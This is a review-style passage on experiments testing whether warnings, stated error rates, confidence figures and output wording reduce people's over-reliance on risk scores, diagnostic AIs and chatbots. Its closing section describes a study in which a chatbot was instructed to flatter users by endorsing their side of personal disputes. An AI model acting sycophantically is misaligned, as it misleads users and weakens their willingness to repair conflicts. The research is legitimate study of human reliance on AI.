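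Participants who saw no score were right 54.2% of the time. Those who saw only the score were right 51.0% of the time, and those who saw both the score and the caution were right 53.5% of the time. None of the differences was significant. When Vaccaro and Waldo asked people how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution.

This is weak evidence that the caution does nothing. With 75 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Accuracy was also a poor measure of whether the caution worked. The scores had not improved accuracy, so they had no clear effect on it for a caution to change, and people who took this caution seriously would lower their estimates for Black defendants, which might make their predictions more or less accurate. The free-text answers are more telling, because they don't mention the caution, which suggests that many participants never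 reached the first stage, noticing it.

Vaccaro and Waldo also ran a second experiment, in which they altered the scores. One group saw each defendant's real score lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three, within the limits of the scale. The first group gave the defendants an average risk rating of 3.88 out of 10, and the second gave the same defendants 5.96. Both groups read identical descriptions, so the false scores caused the difference. No version of this experiment included a caution, so it can't show whether one would have reduced the scores' influence.

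### Testing all of them

In the most direct test, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) recruited 878 Americans who had served on juries but were not lawyers or judges, according to Max Planck Law's summary, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. Juries don't decide bail, but jurors have judged defendants in court. Participants worked on fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the basic set-up, they judged each case on their own, saw the machine's prediction, and judged again.

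The format came from an earlier study by the same two researchers and a colleague, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). Crowdworkers read the sex, age, charge and criminal record of fifty Broward County defendants. They predicted whether each one would reoffend, rated their confidence, saw a computer program's prediction, and then predicted again. Before the task and again with each prediction, they read that the program was right for 68% of defendants. The program had a small effect, mostly moving participants toward predicting no new crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that participants in this study changed their predictions in 7% of cases.

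That 7% limits how much a warning could change predictions in the later experiment. If machine advice changes only seven predictions in a hundred, a warning that eliminated its influence would change only those seven, and one that halved its influence would change three or four.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača first tested the warnings that the Wisconsin court had ordered. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants also did not become better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

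A result like this could arise if people's estimates changed without crossing their decision thresholds, as in the example of the judge with eight defendants. It could also arise if the advice had changed few decisions in the first place. Either way, people in this experiment noticed the cautions and took them seriously enough to revise their estimates, but the effect did not carry through to their decisions.

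The researchers then changed one feature after another to see whether some detail of the design explained the lack of effect on decisions.

The legal language was one possible explanation, since "cross-validation study" and "re-normed" mean little to most people. But warnings in plain language produced essentially the same results. Telling people that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made no difference either. This result bears on the *Harvard Law Review*'s complaint that judges don't learn how strong the criticisms are, but doesn't fully answer it. An accuracy figure gives only a rough idea of their strength, because a person who learns that a program is right two times in three still doesn't know whether its prediction for a particular defendant is too high or too low.

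Another possibility was that participants who had already decided on bail stuck to their choice whatever the machine predicted, so a warning about the machine made no difference. Engel and Grgić-Hlača dropped the first decision, so that people saw the prediction before making any judgment, and the court's warnings still did not affect bail decisions.

Another test included more defendants charged with violent crimes, where wrongly releasing someone could do more harm. This did not change the results, whether the model predicted reoffending in general or only violent reoffending.

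Finally, they told participants after their decisions what the defendant had gone on to do, and paid them for getting it right. This had a small, weakly significant effect. When they added strong graphic warnings to the feedback and payment, the effect became significant, and people followed the machine's advice less.

Unfortunately, people followed the advice less when it was closer to the truth, so the warning made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose a person disagrees with the advice in 100 cases, the advice is right in 60 of them, and the person follows 40% of it, whether it is right or wrong. They get 48 cases right. If a warning reduces both rates to 30%, they get 46 right. If it reduces the rate to 25% for right advice and 35% for wrong advice, they get only 41 right, although they follow the advice about as often overall.

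One possible explanation for this effect is that a strong warning makes people more willing to follow their first impressions when the machine's prediction contradicts them. Those may be the cases where the machine is most useful, for instance when someone with an alarming charge is actually low-risk. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation. It also can't show what the graphics would do alone, because they were combined with feedback and payment.

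Courts couldn't easily reproduce the feedback and payments used in this version. As Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledged, real judges never find out immediately whether they were right, often never find out at all, and normally bear no immediate financial cost for a mistake. Immediate feedback and payments ought to make people more careful with a warning than a judge would be. The warnings didn't change bail decisions without feedback and payments, and they made people reject good advice when these were added.

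### Would judges respond differently?

No judges took part in these experiments, and no one was jailed as a result of them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay people deliberately, reasoning that judges differ in their experience with risk tools, the cases they usually handle and local attitudes to jail, and that these differences would make the results harder to interpret. This isn't convincing, because randomly assigning judges to see or not see the warnings would spread such differences evenly between the groups. The real obstacle is probably recruiting several hundred judges.

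Some evidence suggests that numbers influence judges much as they influence other people, despite judges' training and experience. Vaccaro and Waldo describe a 2006 experiment in which judges rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average sentence of five months, and those who rolled a high number gave eight. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to send a poor defendant to prison and less likely to send a well-off one. Neither experiment tested whether a warning would help.

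*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of 1,891 cases at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges received a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which is simpler than COMPAS. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, but the trial found no significant difference in how often decisions turned out wrong with and without the assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review also finds that judges often override such tools and show little sign of over-reliance.

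If judges do behave that way, lay people may be a poor guide to them, but the difference doesn't strengthen the case for warnings. A warning against relying on a score can do little good where judges already reject the score freely. By the arithmetic in the previous section, it does harm if the score is better than the judge in the cases where they disagree. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that some judges outperform the tools they override while others do worse, so the same warning could improve one judge's decisions and worsen another's.

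A second objection is that the court wrote its warnings for sentencing, but Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested them on bail decisions. Risk is central to bail, while a sentence has several purposes. In *State v. Loomis*, the court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, and noted that the risk of future crime has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves for a past one. A judge who is weighing these other purposes may find it easier to set a score aside. The caution that Northpointe did not develop the tool for sentencing also matters less at a bail hearing, and the ban on using a score to set the length of a sentence does not apply there.

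The experiment therefore probably gave the warnings about accuracy a fair test and the restrictions a poor one. To test the restrictions, the researchers would have to ask people to choose sentences. In bail cases they can compare each decision with what the defendant later did, but there is no such record of the right sentence. They could still test whether a high score lengthened sentences less among people who had seen the restrictions than among those who hadn't.

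### When a score changes what people care about

The warnings in *State v. Loomis* mostly concern whether a score is accurate. But a score can also affect a decision by leading judges to give risk more weight relative to the other things they should consider, even if their estimate of the risk is perfect.

Green and Chen set out to measure this separately from the effect on estimates. They ran an online experiment with 2,140 Americans, none of them chosen for expertise. About half decided whether to release or detain defendants before trial, and the rest decided whether to approve government home improvement loans. In both settings, avoiding risk competes with another aim. Detaining a defendant prevents crimes and missed court dates but takes away the liberty of someone who has not been convicted. Refusing a loan avoids a default but denies help to someone with a low income.

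If people who see a score detain more defendants, they may have raised their estimates of the risk or become less willing to accept the same risk. To distinguish these explanations, Green and Chen needed to know how risky people thought each defendant was. But asking someone to estimate the risk before deciding would make them think about risk, which was the effect under study, so they gave the two tasks to different people. A quarter of the participants estimated the risk for 40 people each, and the others made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people each. In both groups, some participants saw the score and some didn't. Green and Chen used the average estimate for a defendant, among participants with the same information, to approximate what the deciders believed.

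Participants who saw the score also read instructions explaining what the algorithm predicted, what data it had learned from and how accurate it was, and they had to answer comprehension questions correctly before continuing. These instructions in effect gave everyone in this group a disclaimer.

The score made estimates more accurate in both settings. For loans, the average estimate of the chance of default fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely moved, from 22.1% to 23.1%. Green and Chen's simulations suggest that rejections would have dropped to 14.9% if the score had changed only the estimates. People who had seen the score also weighed risk more heavily. They had an 18.8% chance of rejecting an applicant whose risk they estimated at 30%, compared with 8.7% for people who had not seen it.

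In the bail setting, people who saw the score reacted more strongly to differences in risk. Each extra ten points of estimated risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Defendants whom people saw as a 30% risk became about 6 percentage points less likely to be detained, and those seen as a 60% risk became about 9 points more likely. Overall, detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, but it fell more for white defendants than for Black defendants, whose estimated risk was higher on average. In the simulations, the change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

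The design is weakened by the fact that the people who made the decisions never gave their own estimates. In the loan setting, only those who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy. If the deciders paid less attention to the score than the estimators did, they would have gone on rejecting about as many applicants as before, and this would look like a new dislike of risk. That explanation fits the bail results less well, since decisions there did shift with the score. But if seeing the score made people's private estimates more alike, the average estimate would be closer to each person's own view, and decisions would seem to follow risk more closely even if nobody weighed it differently. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related possibility, that the score simply made people more confident in their estimates. The loan experiment in particular needs repeating with people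 who both estimate and decide, even though estimating would make them think about risk.

If the effect is real, a warning about accuracy would not prevent it. A judge could know how often a tool is wrong, reasonably estimate a defendant's risk at 40%, and still detain them when, at the same estimate, the judge would have released them if no score had brought risk to mind. A disclaimer would have to address the decision itself, for example by reminding the judge that risk is only one consideration and naming the others. The restrictions in the Wisconsin notice partly do this, but the court's explanation that sentencing has purposes unrelated to risk is in its opinion, not in the five cautions that judges see.

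Even a reminder might not be enough. Green and Chen's instructions explained the competing considerations to all participants, including those who then saw the score. Participants also did not notice any change in themselves. Those who had seen the score gave less support than the others to basing bail and loan decisions on risk (d = 0.21 and 0.23, respectively), and ranked the importance of risk and other considerations no differently. The trial judge who said that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without COMPAS may also have been sincere but unaware of the score's influence.

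## Experiments on stated error rates and confidence figures

A court could easily add a number to the Wisconsin cautions, such as the tool's error rate or its confidence in a particular output. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that telling lay people about a program's poor accuracy did not change their bail decisions, but rearrest is hard to predict, and their participants had little information besides the program's output. Other researchers have tested such figures on tasks where people can judge for themselves whether the advice looks right.

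### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to imagine they were clinicians looking for Lindsay syndrome, a fictional disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. The ratio of the two colours ranged from 80/20 to 60/40 in either direction.

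For the first 60 samples, participants saw an AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative", above the picture. The simulated AI misjudged every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and no others. Ten of the 60 samples had this mix, so its error rate was 16.7%. The researchers kept these samples out of the first ten so that participants would not distrust the AI from the start. After the 60 samples, they told participants that the AI was switched off and had them classify 25 more alone, to see whether they would keep making its mistake.

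The first experiment had 175 students. All of them read that the AI's recommendations help doctors. One group also read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. (Both figures are rounded.)

While the AI was on, students who were given no figure misclassified 29% of the samples that the AI got wrong. The rate was 20% among those who had read "80% correct" and 13% among those who had read "20% wrong". After the AI was turned off, the rates on the same kind of sample were 19%, 13% and 7%. The groups did about equally well on all other samples.

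Vicente and Matute split each person's 15 samples of this kind into three blocks of five, two with the AI on and one with it off. The only statistically significant difference between groups was in the second block, where students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than those with no figure. The students with no figure had followed the AI more in the second block than in the first, while the others had stayed about as cautious. So the warning may have worked by stopping trust from growing during a run of mostly good advice.

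Vicente and Matute's data don't show that people resist bad advice better if they read the error rate than if they read the accuracy rate, although they conclude this. People shown "20% wrong" differed significantly from people shown no figure, and people shown "80% correct" did not, but the two groups shown a figure did not differ significantly from each other in any block. With 50 to 65 people in each group, one effect can easily reach significance while a slightly smaller one misses it. The gap between 13% and 20% may be real or due to chance.

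Earlier research also found no difference between the phrasings. In *The effect of message framing and timing*, Kim and Song (2020) had people solve a problem with an AI's suggestion after reading a negative statement about its performance, a positive one or none. People accepted the suggestion more, and found it more reasonable, when they had read nothing about performance. Vicente and Matute report that the statements were "20% error rate" and "80% accuracy", and that neither this experiment nor a later one by Kim and Song, about surviving in a desert, found that one phrasing lowered trust more than the other.

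Perhaps people who aren't given an accuracy figure assume that an AI is nearly always right, so even "80% accuracy" lowers their expectations. But Kim and Song measured trust and acceptance, which don't show whether anyone made better decisions.

The students probably needed help telling which recommendations were wrong more than they needed to know the error rate. At the end of Vicente and Matute's experiment, those who had read no figure guessed that the AI had been wrong 22.3% of the time, which was closer to the truth than the guesses of those who had read "20% wrong" (27.3%) or "80% correct" (35%). They still followed the AI more than the others did. All the errors were on samples where the two colours were close to balanced, so a note saying "less reliable when the colours are nearly even" would have narrowed the search for errors from 60 samples to 20. Vicente and Matute did not test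 such a warning.

### One general warning, tested twice

In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute replaced the figure with a general accuracy warning. Half of 198 people recruited online read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The other half read only that such systems can help to reduce human error. The AI now misclassified samples with 60% dark cells. The third experiment repeated this with 243 new people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

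The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions, one in which the AI called healthy samples diseased and one in which it called diseased samples healthy. The direction of the error had no significant effect.

| Group | Second experiment, AI on | Second experiment, AI off | Third experiment, AI on | Third experiment, AI off |
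|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30% | 28% | 35% | 24% |
| Warning | 17% | 14% | 32% | 15% |
| Warning, never had the AI | – | – | 4% | 6% |

The warning had a significant effect in the second experiment. In the third, which used the same wording and task, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. If both experiments measured the same underlying effect, combining them gives an error rate of about 24% for warned users and 32% for unwarned ones. That would be a modest benefit, and the difference between the two results would be due to sampling variation.

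People working without the AI did this task almost perfectly, but the AI's advice led users to misjudge about a third of the samples it got wrong. The warning recovered only 3 of the 31 points of accuracy lost on those samples, about a tenth. Across all 60 samples, warned users made about four mistakes each, compared with about two for people working alone.

Vicente and Matute interpret their results as showing that the warning protected people better after the AI was turned off. In the third experiment, the warned group's error rate no longer differed significantly from that of people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group's did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the best evidence that a warning keeps people from adopting an AI's mistakes is the second experiment, where warned people made fewer errors throughout.

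This was close to an ideal setting for a warning. Unaided participants were right on about 97% of samples and the AI on 83%, so when the two disagreed the AI was nearly always wrong, and more caution could only help. Because participants could judge the samples so well themselves, the experiments couldn't show whether warnings also do harm. Someone who can see that a sample is mostly dark will not reject a correct recommendation because of a warning, but less confident users might. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study in which a warning about bias reduced people's trust in a model that was fair.

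### Warning people about the confidence figure

Unlike a single error rate, a confidence figure can vary from case to case, but it only helps if it is roughly accurate. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when confidence figures are inaccurate, and whether a disclaimer saying so can undo the harm.

Participants looked at a photo of New York, Chicago or San Francisco and guessed the city. They then saw an AI's answer, with its confidence as a percentage, and could change their own. People working alone identified 65.1% of these photos correctly. The AI, again a simulation, was right 70% of the time in every group. Only its displayed confidence differed between groups, averaging 60% in the first, 70% in the second and 80% in the third, and it varied by up to 15 points from photo to photo. The AI was therefore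 underconfident in the first group, well calibrated in the second and overconfident in the third. Each group had 42 people.

After ten practice photos, Li and colleagues asked participants which of these three descriptions fitted their AI. Only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI and 26.2% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, no better than chance. Most thought the AI's confidence figure was about right. They had little way to tell, since nobody had told them the correct answers and their own guesses were often wrong. Even knowing all ten correct answers would have helped little, because an AI that is right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time.

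Participants then classified 30 more photos. The AIs were equally accurate, but people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 40.5% of the time when its average confidence was 60%, 57.0% when it was 70% and 69.6% when it was 80%.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave 126 new people the same task with two kinds of help. Before the practice photos, participants read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an example. The example for the overconfident AI was a system that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box saying they understood. They also learned after each practice photo whether their final answer was right, and at the end of practice how accurate they and the AI had been. They got no feedback on the 30 main photos.

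| Disclosure and feedback | Average confidence shown | Noticed the miscalibration | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% (too low) | 28.6% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| No | 70% (calibrated) | – | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| No | 80% (too high) | 26.2% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| Yes | 60% (too low) | 76.2% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
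| Yes | 70% (calibrated) | – | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| Yes | 80% (too high) | 73.8% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants switched to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that they did not switch to. Under-reliance is high probably because it includes photos on which the participant had already picked the right city, so only the differences between groups mean much. The gain in accuracy is how much more accurate participants' final answers were than their first ones.

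With the help, about three-quarters of participants now recognised the miscalibration. Over 30 photos, those with the overconfident AI adopted about one fewer of its wrong answers but passed up one or two more of its right ones, and their gain in accuracy barely changed. They had overcorrected, switching to the AI's answer 46.1% of the time, less often than people did with the calibrated AI, which was equally accurate.

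Participants who learned that the underconfident AI was more accurate than it claimed trusted its predictions less than those who had not (4.42 against 4.99 out of 7). This is surprising, because the information should have made them rely on the AI more. They did switch to its answers slightly more often (44.9% against 40.5%), but the difference could be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that people may judge an AI as they would a colleague, and take overconfidence for arrogance and low confidence for a lack of skill. Participants may also have confused confidence with accuracy. A later section covers what people think "confidence" means.

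To use the disclosure well, participants would have had to raise or lower each figure by ten points. But the statement did not give the size of the error, and its example had a gap of 20 points when the true gap was 10. Anyone who knew enough to write an exact disclaimer for this AI could have corrected the figure instead. Li and colleagues also think calibrating the figure is the real solution, and their results support this, since the calibrated AI improved people's accuracy by four to six points more than the others did in both experiments.

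The design leaves some doubt about why the disclaimer did not help. Participants received the disclosure and feedback together, so it is unclear which made them notice the miscalibration or which made them distrust the AI. Li and colleagues would have needed one group with only the disclosure and another with only the feedback to separate the effects. People who had the calibrated AI received both and trusted it about as much as before, so feedback alone probably doesn't breed distrust, though their disclosure was also reassuring. The comparison with and without disclosure and feedback is also between two experiments with separately recruited participants, not between randomly assigned groups. With 42 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the overconfident group's gain runs from about −2.4 to +4.0 points. Disclosure and feedback may therefore have repaired a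 good part of the damage or made it slightly worse.

### More checking, but no better choices

A general warning might still help if it prompts users to check the advice against something else. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!* with a simulated hiring task. Ninety-three people acted as recruiters. Nine in ten were full-time students, most of them in psychology. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the five best of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each one.

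The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages about individual applicants.

One group read an explanation of how the AI produced its ratings, along with a warning that such systems might make errors and that it was therefore essential to verify the ratings before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group read only instructions for using the dashboard.

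The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices. The error warning led to more checking. For the first job, warned participants opened 15.2 of the most detailed pages on average, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they opened about twice as many transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot (2.3 against 1.2). Only four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly, but most of the others differed in the same direction.

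The extra checking did not lead to better choices. Warned participants picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. Neither difference was significant. Yet the warned group rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5 versus 3.72, d = 0.62). If this happened in a real personnel department, the warning would mainly make recruiters more confident in shortlists that were no better.

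This may be partly because the task was too easy. The control group already found more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. Among all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants (correlations of 0.28 to 0.49), so checking may well help when the task is harder. But conscientious people may both check more and choose better, in which case a warning that gets other people to open more pages would help less than we would expect from the correlations.

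### A recommendation or a flag

A developer can word the output itself more modestly instead of adding a disclaimer. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of presenting the same model's judgment to 438 clinicians and 516 lay people.

Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Adam and colleagues randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Some participants had no AI advice, while others had advice from a language model that the researchers had either left fair or trained to suggest the police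 more often for African-American and Muslim men. For some the advice was a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and for others a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

Without an AI, clinicians and lay people did not treat the men significantly differently by race or religion, but both groups did when the biased model gave recommendations. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men. Lay people's odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high. If someone called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, for example, odds 1.54 times as high would mean calling the police for about 51% of African-American men. When the same model only raised flags, there were no significant differences by race or religion.

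The flag removed the bias largely by removing the model's influence. The fair model's recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling by 2.74 and lay people's by 2.87. A flag from the same model multiplied clinicians' odds by 1.57 and had no significant effect on lay people, who seem to have ignored both good and bad flags.

Clinicians come closer to appropriate reliance, since they gave some weight to the fair model's flags but no significant weight to the biased model's (odds ratio 0.87). Adam and colleagues suspect that the biased model raised flags so often that clinicians stopped finding them reasonable. But the confidence intervals for the two odds ratios overlap (1.04 to 2.38 for the fair model and 0.57 to 1.33 for the biased one), so the difference may be partly due to chance.

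The two formats also differed in content as well as wording. When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation groups read a recommendation to send it, while the flag groups saw no flag. The study measured whether decisions varied with race and religion, but not whether they were correct. If the model had usually been right about which men were dangerous, people who ignored its flags would have sent some ambulance crews into danger.

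Adam and colleagues compare their flags to risk scores, which also describe a risk without naming an action. Such descriptive wording may not be enough, because institutions often convert scores into actions. In the Loomis case, for example, the prosecutor presented a COMPAS risk score as a reason for a harsher sentence.

### Trials with clinicians

Most of the recent trials with doctors measure how much bad advice misleads them, not whether stating the model's limits protects them. For example, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, compared physicians who received erroneous advice from a language model with physicians who received error-free advice. Both groups had been trained to use AI.

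A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, comes closer to the question. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six written cases with a language model's recommendations. Some also received a "nudge" that combined a reminder of the model's general accuracy with a colour-coded signal of its confidence in each case. By the earlier arithmetic, the colour code should help more than the reminder, because only the colour differs between right and wrong advice. But physicians received both parts or neither, so the trial can't test this. Li and colleagues' second experiment, which also combined its forms of help, has the same weakness.

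The sources cited beside a model's advice can matter a great deal to doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answers. When the model was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases if they found support and 34% if they did not. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 35% of cases if they found support and 92% if they did not.

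The doctors followed wrong advice 8% of the time without a supporting source and 65% of the time with one. Support was not randomly assigned, and doctors inclined to accept an answer may also read its sources more favorably, so some of this difference is probably not due to the citations. The difference is still many times larger than the effect of Vicente and Matute's warning, so a "may contain errors" disclaimer under a well-referenced answer would probably influence readers much less than the references do.

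Experience seems to protect some specialists from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

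*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. These figures are rough because there were only 30 ratings at each level of experience.

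Studies of students and online volunteers may therefore be a better guide to how trainee doctors behave than to how consultants do. A warning has fewer errors to prevent among consultants, as it does among judges who already override scores freely. But medical expertise does not always protect against bad recommendations. In Adam and colleagues' experiment, clinicians were about as susceptible to the biased recommendations as lay people, perhaps because whether to call the police is not a medical question.

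Trainees are also the group for whom researchers most often propose confidence figures. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends them as a possible remedy for young pathologists' over-reliance, and adds that measuring their effect on training would take a dedicated long-term study. Such a study would first have to show that the figures were calibrated for the hospital's own slides. Li and colleagues' results suggest that figures overconfident by ten points would increase over-reliance, and that most trainees wouldn't notice the miscalibration.

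### From simulated tasks to clinics

In a simulation, researchers know the right answer, so they can plant errors, show the warning to a random half of the participants, and compare how many errors each half accepts. In a real clinic, the right answer is often unknown. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online consultations in which an AI listed possible diagnoses. The clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of consultations and the AI's first choice in 60.9%. But they saw the list before deciding, and no one independently established the true diagnosis, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If the clinic added a warning and agreement fell to 75%, nobody could tell whether the clinicians had rejected bad advice or good advice.

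Simulated patients are easier to deal with than real ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial with voice-based virtual patients, lists pain, anxiety, interruptions and the consequences of a live decision among the things its set-up could not reproduce. Higher stakes could make a doctor take a warning more seriously, but interruptions could mean that the doctor never reads it or has no time to act on it.

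Vicente and Matute's online participants also read the warning only once and finished the task in about 13 or 14 minutes, so the experiment did not test habituation. A doctor would have years to learn from the tool's mistakes, which may matter more than any statement about them. According to the University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), an account of research at its business school, users who had read that an AI was competent forgave its small errors more easily, but no favourable description could restore their trust after a major one. A disclaimer may well matter most in the first weeks, before users have seen the tool fail.

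The AIs in these experiments also make errors much more often than a hospital would tolerate in many kinds of tool. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong on one sample in six, and the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Users therefore see plenty of evidence that the warning is true. If a tool failed once in 200 cases, the warning would seem unnecessary for months, and the failure would come when the doctor had good reason to expect correct advice.

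Finally, the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is, so the same accuracy figure can mean something quite different in a clinic than in an experiment. Half of the samples in Vicente and Matute's task showed the disease. Suppose a tool gives the right answer for 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people. If half of the people tested are ill, 80% of those who test positive have the disease. If only 1 in 100 is ill, then among 1,000 people the tool flags 8 of the 10 who are ill and 198 of the 990 who are healthy, so only about 4% of those who test positive have the disease. A doctor who reads "80% correct" as the chance that a positive result is right will be about right in the first case and wrong by a factor of about 20 in the second. This misreading has occurred in prenatal screening, which a later section covers. Experiments with balanced samples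 can't show whether a stated error rate would cause it, because in them the misreading gives the right answer.

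## Experiments on chatbot warnings and expressions of doubt

Chatbots seldom show users a confidence figure. Any warning they give is in words, either a fixed notice on every answer or an expression of doubt about one answer, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". By the earlier arithmetic, only doubt about one answer can directly help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and only if it appears mostly with the wrong ones.

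### A reminder under every answer

Bo and colleagues tested a fixed notice on 400 Americans recruited online, of whom 397 passed the attention checks. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, both before and after reading advice from GPT-4o. Good answers earned a small bonus. The researchers prepared good and bad versions of the advice beforehand and chose between them at random, so its quality doesn't reflect how good GPT-4o was.

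One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify and adapt it because "I may not have complete information about your context". A third saw advice with uncertain words highlighted in colour, and a fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without naming it.

The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, "followed" means the person moved more than halfway to the chatbot's figure.

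| Kind of advice | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Logic: ratio | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| With reminder | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Answer not named | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

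On the logic questions, all three techniques reduced over-reliance. Leaving out the answer and highlighting also seemed to make people follow less of the good advice, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly raised the appropriate reliance ratio. On the jars, none of the techniques significantly raised that ratio, and leaving out the answer clearly reduced the use of good advice. The share of people who used good advice fell from 91% to 67%, counting any movement towards the advice as reliance.

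The evidence for the reminder is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.04 suggests. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The p-values appear to be one-sided, because the same table gives 0.5 for a comparison between two equal rates, where a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test of the reminder would therefore give about 0.08. The reminder's result was also the best of six, from three techniques on two tasks. If none of the techniques worked, six independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower about 22% of the time.

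The reminder did not clearly lead to more right answers either. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own and 46.1% after reading the advice, with no significant differences between groups. Someone who always chose the better of the two answers would have got 62.1%. The ratio can improve without accuracy improving because it counts rejecting bad advice as a success even when the person's own answer is also wrong.

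If the reminder did work on the logic questions, that may be because people can check an argument against the text of the question, but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. However, the groups with and without the reminder spent about the same time on the advice, so there is little sign of extra checking. Bo and colleagues suggest that the reminder added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of agreeing. Each person saw it only four times, too few to show whether the effect would last.

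### Banners about flattery

In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 2,610 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot, for example one in which they had excluded someone. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that this kind of agreement and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

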